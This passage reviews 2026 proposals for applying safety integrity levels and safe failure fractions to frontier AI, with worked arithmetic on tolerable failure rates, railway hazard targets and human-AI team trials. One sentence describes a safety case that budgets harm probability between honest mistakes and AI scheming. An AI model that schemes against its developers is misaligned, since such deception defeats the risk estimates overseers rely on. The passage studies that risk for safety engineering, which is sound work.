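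In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) suggest developing an equivalent of SILs for the most advanced AI models. They see the levels developers already use, such as Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, as a possible starting point. However, those levels depend on a model's capabilities, while a SIL limits how often a safety function may fail. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge long-standing reservations about SILs and expect many quantitative methods to work poorly for such unpredictable systems. They also note that it is unclear which hazardous events developers should consider and who should decide.

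Other proposals start with numbers. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) contains an example of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. It limits the probability of harm without human malice to 1 in 20,000, and divides this equally between scheming and honest mistakes. If the 1 in 40,000 for mistakes applied to each task, a developer could turn it into a target for the fraction:

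Required fraction = 1 − (tolerable rate of harm / failure rate)

Model B, which fails 5% of its tasks, would need a safe failure fraction of 99.95%, while Model A, which fails 30%, would need about 99.99%. A single target for all models would therefore be too strict for some or too lenient for others.

*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) assigns probabilities to separate layers of protection around a caregiver robot, including 0.90 and 0.92. The paper calls its estimates illustrative and bases them on results for comparable components. The experience with checkers suggests that such results may not hold for a different robot. If the 0.92 were the chance that a protective layer works when needed, it would fall in the SIL 1 band.

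Critics doubt that AI can meet these standards. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on railways, argues that models with 80–99% accuracy fall short of the hazard rates that SILs require, and remain vulnerable to data unlike any they have seen. Accuracy and hazard rates are not directly comparable, because a wrong output need not be dangerous, but a rough calculation supports the argument. A model that makes one decision per second with 99% accuracy makes 36 errors an hour. To stay within the 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour that SIL 1 allows, no more than one error in 3.6 million could be dangerous and go unstopped. A real system could combine several decisions before acting, which would help, but it would often repeat an error on successive camera images.

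*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) criticises AI researchers for doing little to adapt the general methods of safety engineering, in which engineers first identify hazards and then set a target for each safety function. On that view, reporting a safe failure fraction for a general-purpose model is premature until someone specifies its intended use.

*Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) argues against scoring an AI system in isolation, because even an imperfect system can improve safety if it catches mistakes that tired or distracted people miss. It proposes measuring how much safer people become with the system's help. Wu and colleagues' trial with 101 physicians had two results that a safe failure fraction measured on the model alone would not have predicted. Physicians with access to AI gave better advice than those without it,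 but they often left out useful recommendations that the AI had made, and still scored below many AI systems working alone.
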